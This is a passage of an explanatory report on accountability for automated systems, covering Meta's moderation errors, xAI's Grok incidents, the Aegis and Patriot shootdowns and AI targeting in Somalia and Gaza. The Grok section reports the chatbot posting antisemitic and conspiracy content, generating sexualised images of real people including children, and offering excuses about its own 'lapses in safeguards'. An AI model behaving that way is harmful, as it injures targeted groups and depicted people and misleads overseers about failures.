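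Most of the posts were in English and came from more than 60 countries, so poor understanding of Palestinian Arabic cannot explain most of the removals. Human Rights Watch blamed Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, heavy reliance on automation, and apparent deference to governments that asked for removals. It called the censorship "systemic and global". "Systemic" fits the cases it documented in the sense that the same policies and tools repeatedly produced similar errors, but we can't tell from those cases how common the errors were relative to the billions of posts Meta left alone.

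### Myanmar and the harm Meta missed

The main charge against Facebook in Myanmar was that it had removed too little hate speech. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Officers, monks and ordinary users had spent years spreading hatred of them on Facebook, and activists had repeatedly warned the company. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 the company had only two people reviewing Burmese posts.

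Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been "too slow" to act. That November, after another review by BSR, it conceded that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. It banned military leaders and hired more Burmese speakers. "Too slow" suggests that the company was taking the right steps but took them late. Amnesty International (2022) argued that Meta "knew or should have known" that its algorithms were spreading hatred of the Rohingya. If Meta knew, that points to misconduct, whereas if it only should have known, that points to negligence. The warnings and the number of reviewers make negligence easy to argue. They are also some evidence of knowledge, but it is harder to show what particular executives understood about the likely consequences.

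Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the refugees' lawyers asked the court to apply Burmese law if Meta used Section 230 as a defense. Facebook had admitted being slow, but that admission did not accept legal responsibility.

### How "mistakes" became a reason to change the rules

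On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been wrong. Zuckerberg announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*), and acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer harmful posts as a result.

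This time, Meta presented wrongful removals as evidence that the whole system was at fault. Human Rights Watch had said much the same about automation thirteen months earlier. But according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, Meta kept using software to look for the most serious violations, including terrorism, and would wait for complaints about lesser ones. Palestinians whose posts had been removed for mentioning Hamas therefore had less reason to expect the change to help them than Americans arguing about immigration did.

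Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme and allowed some insults to immigrants, women and transgender people that it had previously banned. These were changes to the rules, so the word "mistakes", which describes failures to apply a rule correctly, does not cover them. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission about automated errors, noting that some had censored LGBTQ+ content, but hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions to everyone.

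In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta claimed to have halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while most kinds of violating content remained about as rare as before. Better software may have let the company make fewer mistakes without missing more violations, but Meta had also narrowed its rules, and posts it now allows no longer count as violations. The figures alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

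### Banned accounts and AI reviewers

In 2025 many users said Meta had disabled their Facebook or Instagram accounts for no reason, in some cases after falsely accusing them of sexually exploiting children. In June Meta admitted that a "technical error" had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied that wrongful bans had increased more widely. A banned user can lose years of photographs or a business's customers, and an accusation of child abuse is a serious harm in itself. Without figures for bans and successful appeals, outsiders could not confirm Meta's explanation or users' suspicion that its AI had caused the bans.

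Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed another bug, which had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. The company also announced that the Oversight Board would review how Meta disables accounts, for the first time. Meta already let users remove a first strike for a less serious violation, including one applied by mistake, by completing a course on the relevant policy. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) counts more than two million strikes removed.

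In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would rely more on advanced AI and less on outside contractors. It said it would introduce the new systems over several years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company reportedly aimed to raise the share above 90 per cent for some formats by the end of the year.

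According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees told the *Guardian* in November that the result was "a mess". They said the AI missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that so few staff remained that users struggled to get errors corrected. Meta replied that its latest systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 per cent more violations.

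If Meta's figures are right, this is an improvement and not just a different threshold. But the figures are averages, so the AI could do better overall and still do worse in Palestinian Arabic or Burmese, where Meta's earlier failures were most serious. Reducing initial errors also helps little if the people who used to correct them have gone.

### What users and regulators can check

In 2023 Meta published no error rates for its automated moderation. It now publishes its "precision", the share of its removals that were correct, estimated from samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives this as about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one removal in twelve was wrong.

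Meta has also stressed a more flattering number, reporting in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. Since people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, that could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. In the example with the 25 per cent threshold, the software wrongly hides only 1.2 per cent of all comments, but these make up 40 per cent of the comments it hides. Precision also doesn't measure the violations Meta misses, and a global average can conceal a much worse result in one language.

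Governments' role in removals is even harder to check. Israel's state attorney's office reportedly sent platforms 9,500 removal requests in the first weeks of the 2023 war, nearly 60 per cent of them to Meta. In 2021 Meta promised to publish more about such requests, including those about posts that were legal but might break its own rules. In December 2025 it was still building the system to count them. It had also stopped work on telling users more specifically why they received each strike, saying it had higher priorities.

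The EU's Digital Services Act gives people in Europe more information about moderation decisions and more ways to contest them. A platform must explain why it removed a post and say whether it used automation, and it must not decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can take a dispute to an independent body. Large platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, undergo audits and give approved researchers access to data. Meta told the Oversight Board that it now includes figures on account restrictions in its European reports.

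These rights depend on enforcement. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, and that its appeals process did not let users properly explain their side or submit evidence. The Commission can demand internal records that users cannot see, including records of who set a threshold and what errors they expected. But the Act protects only users in the EU, so someone in Gaza whose appeal is rejected by the same classifier that removed the post has no right under it to a human decision.

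## Grok on X, 2025–2026: from "unauthorized modification" to regulatory investigation

Unlike Meta's software, which judges posts that people write, the chatbot Grok writes its own. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can tag Grok in a conversation, and it replies publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and owns X. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Grok spread a conspiracy theory about South Africa, praised Hitler and produced sexualised pictures of real people, including children. xAI attributed the first failure to an unauthorised change and the second to old code, while X threatened to punish users for the third. British and European regulators began investigating the pictures and were still doing so in the autumn of 2026.

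### May 2025: an unnamed employee

A system prompt consists of written instructions that a chatbot's developer places before the user's message. It can specify the tone to take, the sources to rely on or the subjects to avoid. A developer can change the chatbot's behaviour in every conversation at once by editing a few sentences of the prompt, without retraining the model.

The effect of a system prompt instruction can be hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and still just predict the next word. An instruction to be blunt about politics can therefore make the model imitate many kinds of blunt writing from its training data, including kinds the developer did not want.

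On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next night that "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X" at about 3:15 a.m., as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also quotes xAI as saying, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

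"Unauthorized" is a mild misconduct label, and xAI applied it to a person inside the company. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not name anyone or say what had happened to the staff involved. The label makes xAI look like the victim of a rule-breaker, but by using it xAI also admitted that somebody could change what Grok told the public without approval. SpaceDaily reported that Musk had himself accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". His accusation made people wonder who had edited the prompt, though it is not evidence that he did.

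xAI reversed the change and published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised a "24/7 monitoring team" and new checks to stop employees editing the prompt without review. Its review process may already have failed once, because xAI had blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised change too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

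### July 2025: old code and a new instruction

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's first statement that day, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), said that "xAI has taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that until then the company had no effective filter between Grok and the public.

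Four days later xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and explained it more fully, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI had updated code that ran before Grok replied. The update changed Grok's behaviour by "unexpectedly incorporating a set of deprecated instructions", which xAI had stopped using but had not deleted. These instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts and made it more likely to echo extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt. It also froze Grok's account on X, although people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

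The timing supports xAI's explanation, since by its account the trouble appeared the morning after the update and several days after the company added the new instruction. But xAI also deleted that instruction on 8 July, so it probably suspected that the wording had contributed. The old code and the new instruction could easily have caused the trouble together. Calling the code the "root cause" drew attention away from the instruction, which xAI had added on purpose.

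Musk also partly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reported that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and that the European Commission received a complaint about its remarks on Polish politicians. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts.

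### The turn of 2026: sexualised pictures

By the end of 2025, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to change the picture, and many asked it to undress women and children. Thirty-five US attorneys general cited an analysis that had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). California's attorney general cited another analysis, which found that more than half of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas showed people in minimal clothing. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have produced 20,000 sexually suggestive images in about three hours, so the second analysis probably examined only a sample.

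Replies from Grok's account attributed the pictures to "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's answer to a user is weak evidence of what its developer has found, since the model may generate a plausible excuse. The company's position came from X's Safety account, which warned in early January that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face "the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X was still referring journalists to this statement when Britain's regulator opened its investigation.

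On 14 January xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters found Grok still generated sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

| Failure | Who or what the company blamed | Repair | Time taken | What came next |
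|---|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | An unnamed employee | Reversed the change, published the prompts, promised tighter review and monitoring | Less than two days | An instruction to make politically incorrect claims |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Old code; in Musk's account, also manipulation by users | Removed the code and the new instruction, froze the account | 16 hours for the code | Grok 4 |
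| Sexualised pictures, 2025–26 | Users | Restricted image editing | About three weeks | Image generation continued under restrictions |

### "The user misused it"

Blaming the user resembles blaming the operator, but a user may intend the result. Rafaela Vasquez failed to stop Uber's car from doing something nobody wanted, whereas someone who asks Grok to undress a classmate wants the picture it produces. The case against such a user is therefore stronger than the case against an inattentive driver, and X was right that using Grok to make illegal material should have consequences.

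This doesn't make xAI blameless. Grok made the pictures with xAI's software and published them on xAI's platform. xAI also had reason to expect the requests. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says that the company built a "spicy mode" for explicit content into its image models and used it as a selling point. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, had already fined a website that used AI to undress people in photographs. xAI restricted editing for everyone once it was under pressure, so it evidently had some means of prevention. A strict filter would also block some harmless edits, as Meta's thresholds do, but that is a weak reason to let strangers edit photographs to undress children.

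Threatening users does not change the product, much as retraining the nurse would not change the dosing program. It also comes too late for the person in the picture, who never accepted Grok's terms and, like the victims in Key Largo, could not have prevented the harm.

The 35 attorneys general acknowledged that "bad actors" were involved but said xAI had designed some of Grok's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). They wanted xAI to act against users who had made illegal images, remove Grok's ability to make them, and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). The last demand would give X users something like the right to withdraw that van de Poel asks for, but it wouldn't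 help people who aren't on X.

### From misuse to possible illegality

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation (Ofcom, 2026). It said the pictures might amount to intimate image abuse or child sexual abuse material, and asked whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service. Ofcom welcomed the new restrictions X announced later that week but continued its investigation to find out "what went wrong".

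In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). British law gave Ofcom little power over standalone chatbots, so it could investigate X for illegal pictures on the platform but not xAI for building a system that made them. Ofcom then planned to audit Grok on X by having its researchers test it from accounts Ofcom controlled.

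Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties concerning illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, but X had fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as open, with another update due later in the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

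The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced them, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Commission had reached no decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. It had fined X 120 million euros in late 2025 for its blue checkmarks and other breaches unrelated to these pictures. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US government now supports X's attempt to overturn that fine.

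California used the strongest language. On 16 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop creating or facilitating such images and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking. Bonta called the material "potentially illegal", but the order's list of demands described the conduct, without qualification, as a violation of state law. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) noted that one of the laws, on deepfake pornography, had been in force for only two weeks. The American Bazaar reported that a month later Bonta's office was still investigating, seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and holding discussions with xAI.

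Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains that data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain are investigating whether the companies had a lawful basis for processing people's photographs. Their approach focuses on the person in the picture, even if the image is not obscene enough to be criminal. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation. The blocks protected people sooner than any of the Western proceedings could, but they also cut off every lawful use.

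### Good incident practice or a standing choice

xAI deserves some credit for how it explained the first two failures. It gave the time of each change, described a mechanism and apologised for the second, whereas Meta spoke of a "technical error" and left outsiders to guess. Publishing the prompts also had a cost for xAI, because it let journalists see the instruction about politically incorrect claims. A company determined to hide its choices would not have made that so easy. And since the May and July failures had different immediate causes, the second does not prove that xAI ignored the first.

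But each explanation identified only the immediate cause, as did the inquiries that the Columbia board criticised. xAI's checks on employees after May could not stop an ordinary software update from reviving old instructions in July. Publishing the prompts apparently did not alert anyone to those instructions either, because they entered through other code. The promised monitoring team, if it existed by then, did not prevent 16 hours of exposure.

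The pictures look more like the result of a standing choice than the earlier failures do, because xAI could not blame a rogue employee or a bad update for a system that did what users asked. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI had removed its guardrails or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The small team and the missing assessment are good evidence of negligence, but they do not show that managers expected these pictures and accepted them.

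A class action filed in January alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and "has chosen instead to capitalize" on demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Vergnolle also links to a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Either claim would amount to misconduct if proved, but neither has been so far.

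The companies hold the records that could settle the matter. After the July posts, a US Senate task force asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place, and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign of trouble (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Clean test results would support xAI's account of unforeseen faults. If nobody ran such tests, that would point to negligence, and if someone saw warnings and approved the release anyway, to recklessness. The prompt's edit history would show who made the change in May and whether a manager had approved it.

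Reading the prompts is not enough to answer these questions, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and on filters that the public cannot see. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A judge later refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

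For the pictures, the most useful document would be a risk assessment written before X users could edit photographs with Grok. The annual reports leave Grok out, but X may have assessed it separately, which is why the Commission's question about a separate assessment matters. If that assessment predicted requests to undress people, investigators could compare it with the safeguards xAI had at launch.

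## Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003: operator error in automated air defence

When the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its investigators had the ship's computer tapes, which recorded the plane's flight and the buttons the crew pressed. They concluded that the crew had erred despite correct information from the computer. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Their computers were wrong, and the crews had been trained to trust them. Both systems used rules that engineers had written, not machine learning.

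### What the crew of the Vincennes believed

The USS *Vincennes* was a cruiser with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles to track and attack many targets at once. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

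Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code in a mode that any aircraft can use | Also a code in a military mode, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
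| Altitude at the decision to fire | Over 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its assigned air corridor | Veering into an attack position |

The first error involved identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query. The sailor responsible for identification aimed his query at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The device kept checking for replies from that distance until he changed the setting by hand, which he didn't do for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew on. The device probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the plane was an F-14, although Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

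One officer jumped up and suggested that the plane might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew continued to identify it as an F-14. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the command team, called out that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting, while his own console showed it climbing. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a faulty gun.

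Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how the crew could have misread accurate data. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they perceive to fit what they expect. This is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator called out only the distance and others took the numbers for altitudes. Distances of 11, 10 and 9 miles would sound much like a plane descending from 11,000 feet. The inquiry could not determine how the misreading happened.

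### Whether the display invited the error

A U.S. Naval Institute article (2003) attributes the shootdown partly to similar track numbers and a confusing display of altitude. Fogarty's own evidence lends this some support. Rogers and his senior officers worked from large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Someone had to read it aloud from a smaller console and compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing. One large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line, so an airliner three or four miles from the middle could look off course.

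A more speculative explanation is that the crew looked up the airliner under its old track number. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131 to match a report from another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*. Soon afterwards, a British ship transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships, but a person could still have used the old number. There is no evidence that the sailors who reported the descent did so.

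The display did not make the mistake inevitable. The captain of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw that the plane was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. The captain and crew of the *Sides* had an easier task, since the plane was not heading for their ship and they were not in the gun battle.

### "It functioned as designed"

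Fogarty called Aegis's performance "excellent" and wrote that "it functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed and pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

These statements fairly describe the radar and the computers, but they leave out the screens, which were also part of the design. In the same review, Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and asked for more "human engineering" of the displays. A system can work as designed even when the design is poor. Elish found a similar gap in the certification of autopilots.

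If Aegis had "worked as designed", the main explanation left was operator error. When the findings leaked, Time reported that "blame fell not on the machines but on the men". Yet the crew only partly fit Elish's moral crumple zone, because their superiors excused them. Fogarty found no negligence. Crowe argued that Iran's actions were the proximate cause, since its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into it. He also doubted that the false altitude had decided the matter for Rogers, but General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it "may have been pivotal".

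### Medals and new displays

Crist gave a letter of censure to one officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who had passed the false reports to Rogers without checking the console in front of him. According to the endorsements attached to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe objected that Lustig was not culpable and that publicity would defeat the purpose of a private letter meant to teach a lesson. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

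The following year Rogers received the Legion of Merit and a new command ashore. The accompanying letter praised his handling of the gunboats and did not mention the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*. Lustig also received a medal, and his citation did not mention the airliner either, according to a *Washington Post* story reproduced in *"Exceptionally meritorious conduct" by USS Vincennes officers* (2015).

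The Navy had treated Glenn Brindel, captain of the frigate USS *Stark*, very differently. The Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission* recounts that the Navy forced him out after he failed to defend his ship against a 1987 Iraqi missile attack that killed 37 American sailors. The cases differ because Brindel had failed in a captain's first duty, which is to protect his ship. But another captain could reasonably conclude from the two cases that holding fire was riskier for his career than firing.

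The first public account had also favoured the crew. In it, Crowe said the plane had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist planned to correct a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". That instruction had made the airliner a suspect before anyone reported an F-14. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting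 liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

### How Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

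In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar tracked the plane as it began to descend, and Patriot's computer compared its flight profile with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they covered many missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending jet met them. The crew's screen displayed a symbol showing a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query, and the lack of a reply met another of the criteria.

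The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though the Tornado might not have answered in that mode either if its IFF had lost power.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

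The crew formally made the decision to fire, but they had almost nothing to go on except the computer's classification, and they had to either accept it or risk their lives by assuming it was wrong. Unlike Uber's test driver, they had been paying attention. Their position was closer to that of the nurse who sees a recommended dose but not the weight used to calculate it.

The missile killed both of the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*). In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported in a public summary that Patriot had classified one of the two planes as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado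 was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not reconstruct the F/A-18 shootdown step by step, and the board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. According to Fox News, in a third incident a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

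### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would then endanger friendly aircraft, even with software that was almost always right.

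The Board and the British inquiry largely agreed about what had gone wrong.

| Problem | British inquiry | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A hidden fault in the Tornado and missing codes at the battery | The encrypted mode "performed very poorly", as exercises had already shown |
| Software and rules | Criteria too broad, and rules of engagement too weak to protect friendly aircraft | Software, displays and procedures poorly matched to the war |
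| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Operators learned to trust the software |
| Communications | The battery lacked a full picture of the airspace | Air defence systems shared too little data |
| Airspace | Planners ignored Patriot positions when setting routes, and instructions on flying without IFF were misleading | Aircraft needed safe return corridors |

They differed more in emphasis. Most of the British recommendations concerned IFF and coordination between planners and operators, whereas the Board also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions. SpaceNews read this as a finding that Patriot had "too much autonomy".

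Crews have good reason to trust a system's measurements more than its classifications, so the lessons of the two cases conflict less than they seem to. On the *Vincennes*, more faith in the computer might have saved the airliner, because Aegis was right about things it measured, such as altitude. Patriot wrongly inferred that a descending object was a missile. More human control takes time, however, which a crew under a real missile attack may not have. The Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements against ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

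### Many causes and nobody to answer for them

Patriot, too, arguably worked as designed. Its computer applied the criteria that people had programmed into it, and the British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The conclusion that Aegis had worked as designed in 1988 left the crew's mistakes as the explanation, but the same conclusion about Patriot would clear the crew as well as the machine and direct attention to whoever had chosen the criteria, the rules and the training.

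Neither inquiry's summary names those people or reports that anyone was disciplined. The British government told the House of Lords that "no single cause was to blame", according to Hansard (2004). That was true, and listing many causes was useful for repairs. A verdict of operator error would have led to retraining or punishing the crew, and the Royal Air Force might not have looked for IFF failures that gave pilots no warning. The inquiry's reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every such failure and an IFF check after each take-off. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

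The list of causes did less for accountability. Britain could repair mostly its own failings, because Patriot's software and training were American. The inquiry could send its report to the US investigators and ask British liaison officers to follow up, but it could not make anyone explain why the criteria were so broad. In Bovens's terms, the inquiry was a forum without power over some of the most important actors.

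The Defense Science Board came closer to alleging negligence. It called the poor performance of IFF "not exactly a surprise" and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Someone in the Pentagon must therefore have known of the danger before the war, but the public summary does not identify which office should have acted. This is again Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, here within a single government department.

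A list of causes can spread accountability if investigators assign each cause to an office that must explain it and report on how it is fixed. Crowe's list for the *Vincennes* could hardly do that, because he named six "villains of the piece", including the gunboats, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time, and described them all as things Rogers could not control. The British list was better because most of its items were things that somebody had chosen or could change.

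Patriot remained in service. In 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still described it as a defence against both missiles and aircraft, and the Army had just finished testing another version of the Patriot software.

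## Project Maven in Somalia and Lavender in Gaza: trying out targeting systems in war

In December 2017 the US military installed Project Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase in Somalia, where early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses. Six years later, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. Project Maven's models learned from examples, as Lavender reportedly did, while Aegis and Patriot followed rules written by engineers. Whoever deploys models that learn from examples has to decide how many errors to accept.

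### From a box on a screen to a strike

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017, began with computer vision, software that finds objects in pictures. Developers train a model on thousands of images in which people have labelled objects such as vehicles. The model then marks whatever looks similar in new images. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the programme, *Project Maven* (2026), describes a presentation in which labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appeared over a James Bond chase. The Pentagon wanted software to label drone footage in the same way, because analysts who watched it all day still missed a lot.

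Manson explained in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that in one early case Microsoft limited its model to two classes, people and vehicles, because anything finer was too hard. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the difference might come down to three pixels. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, so a model that labels everybody "person" cannot settle whom to attack.

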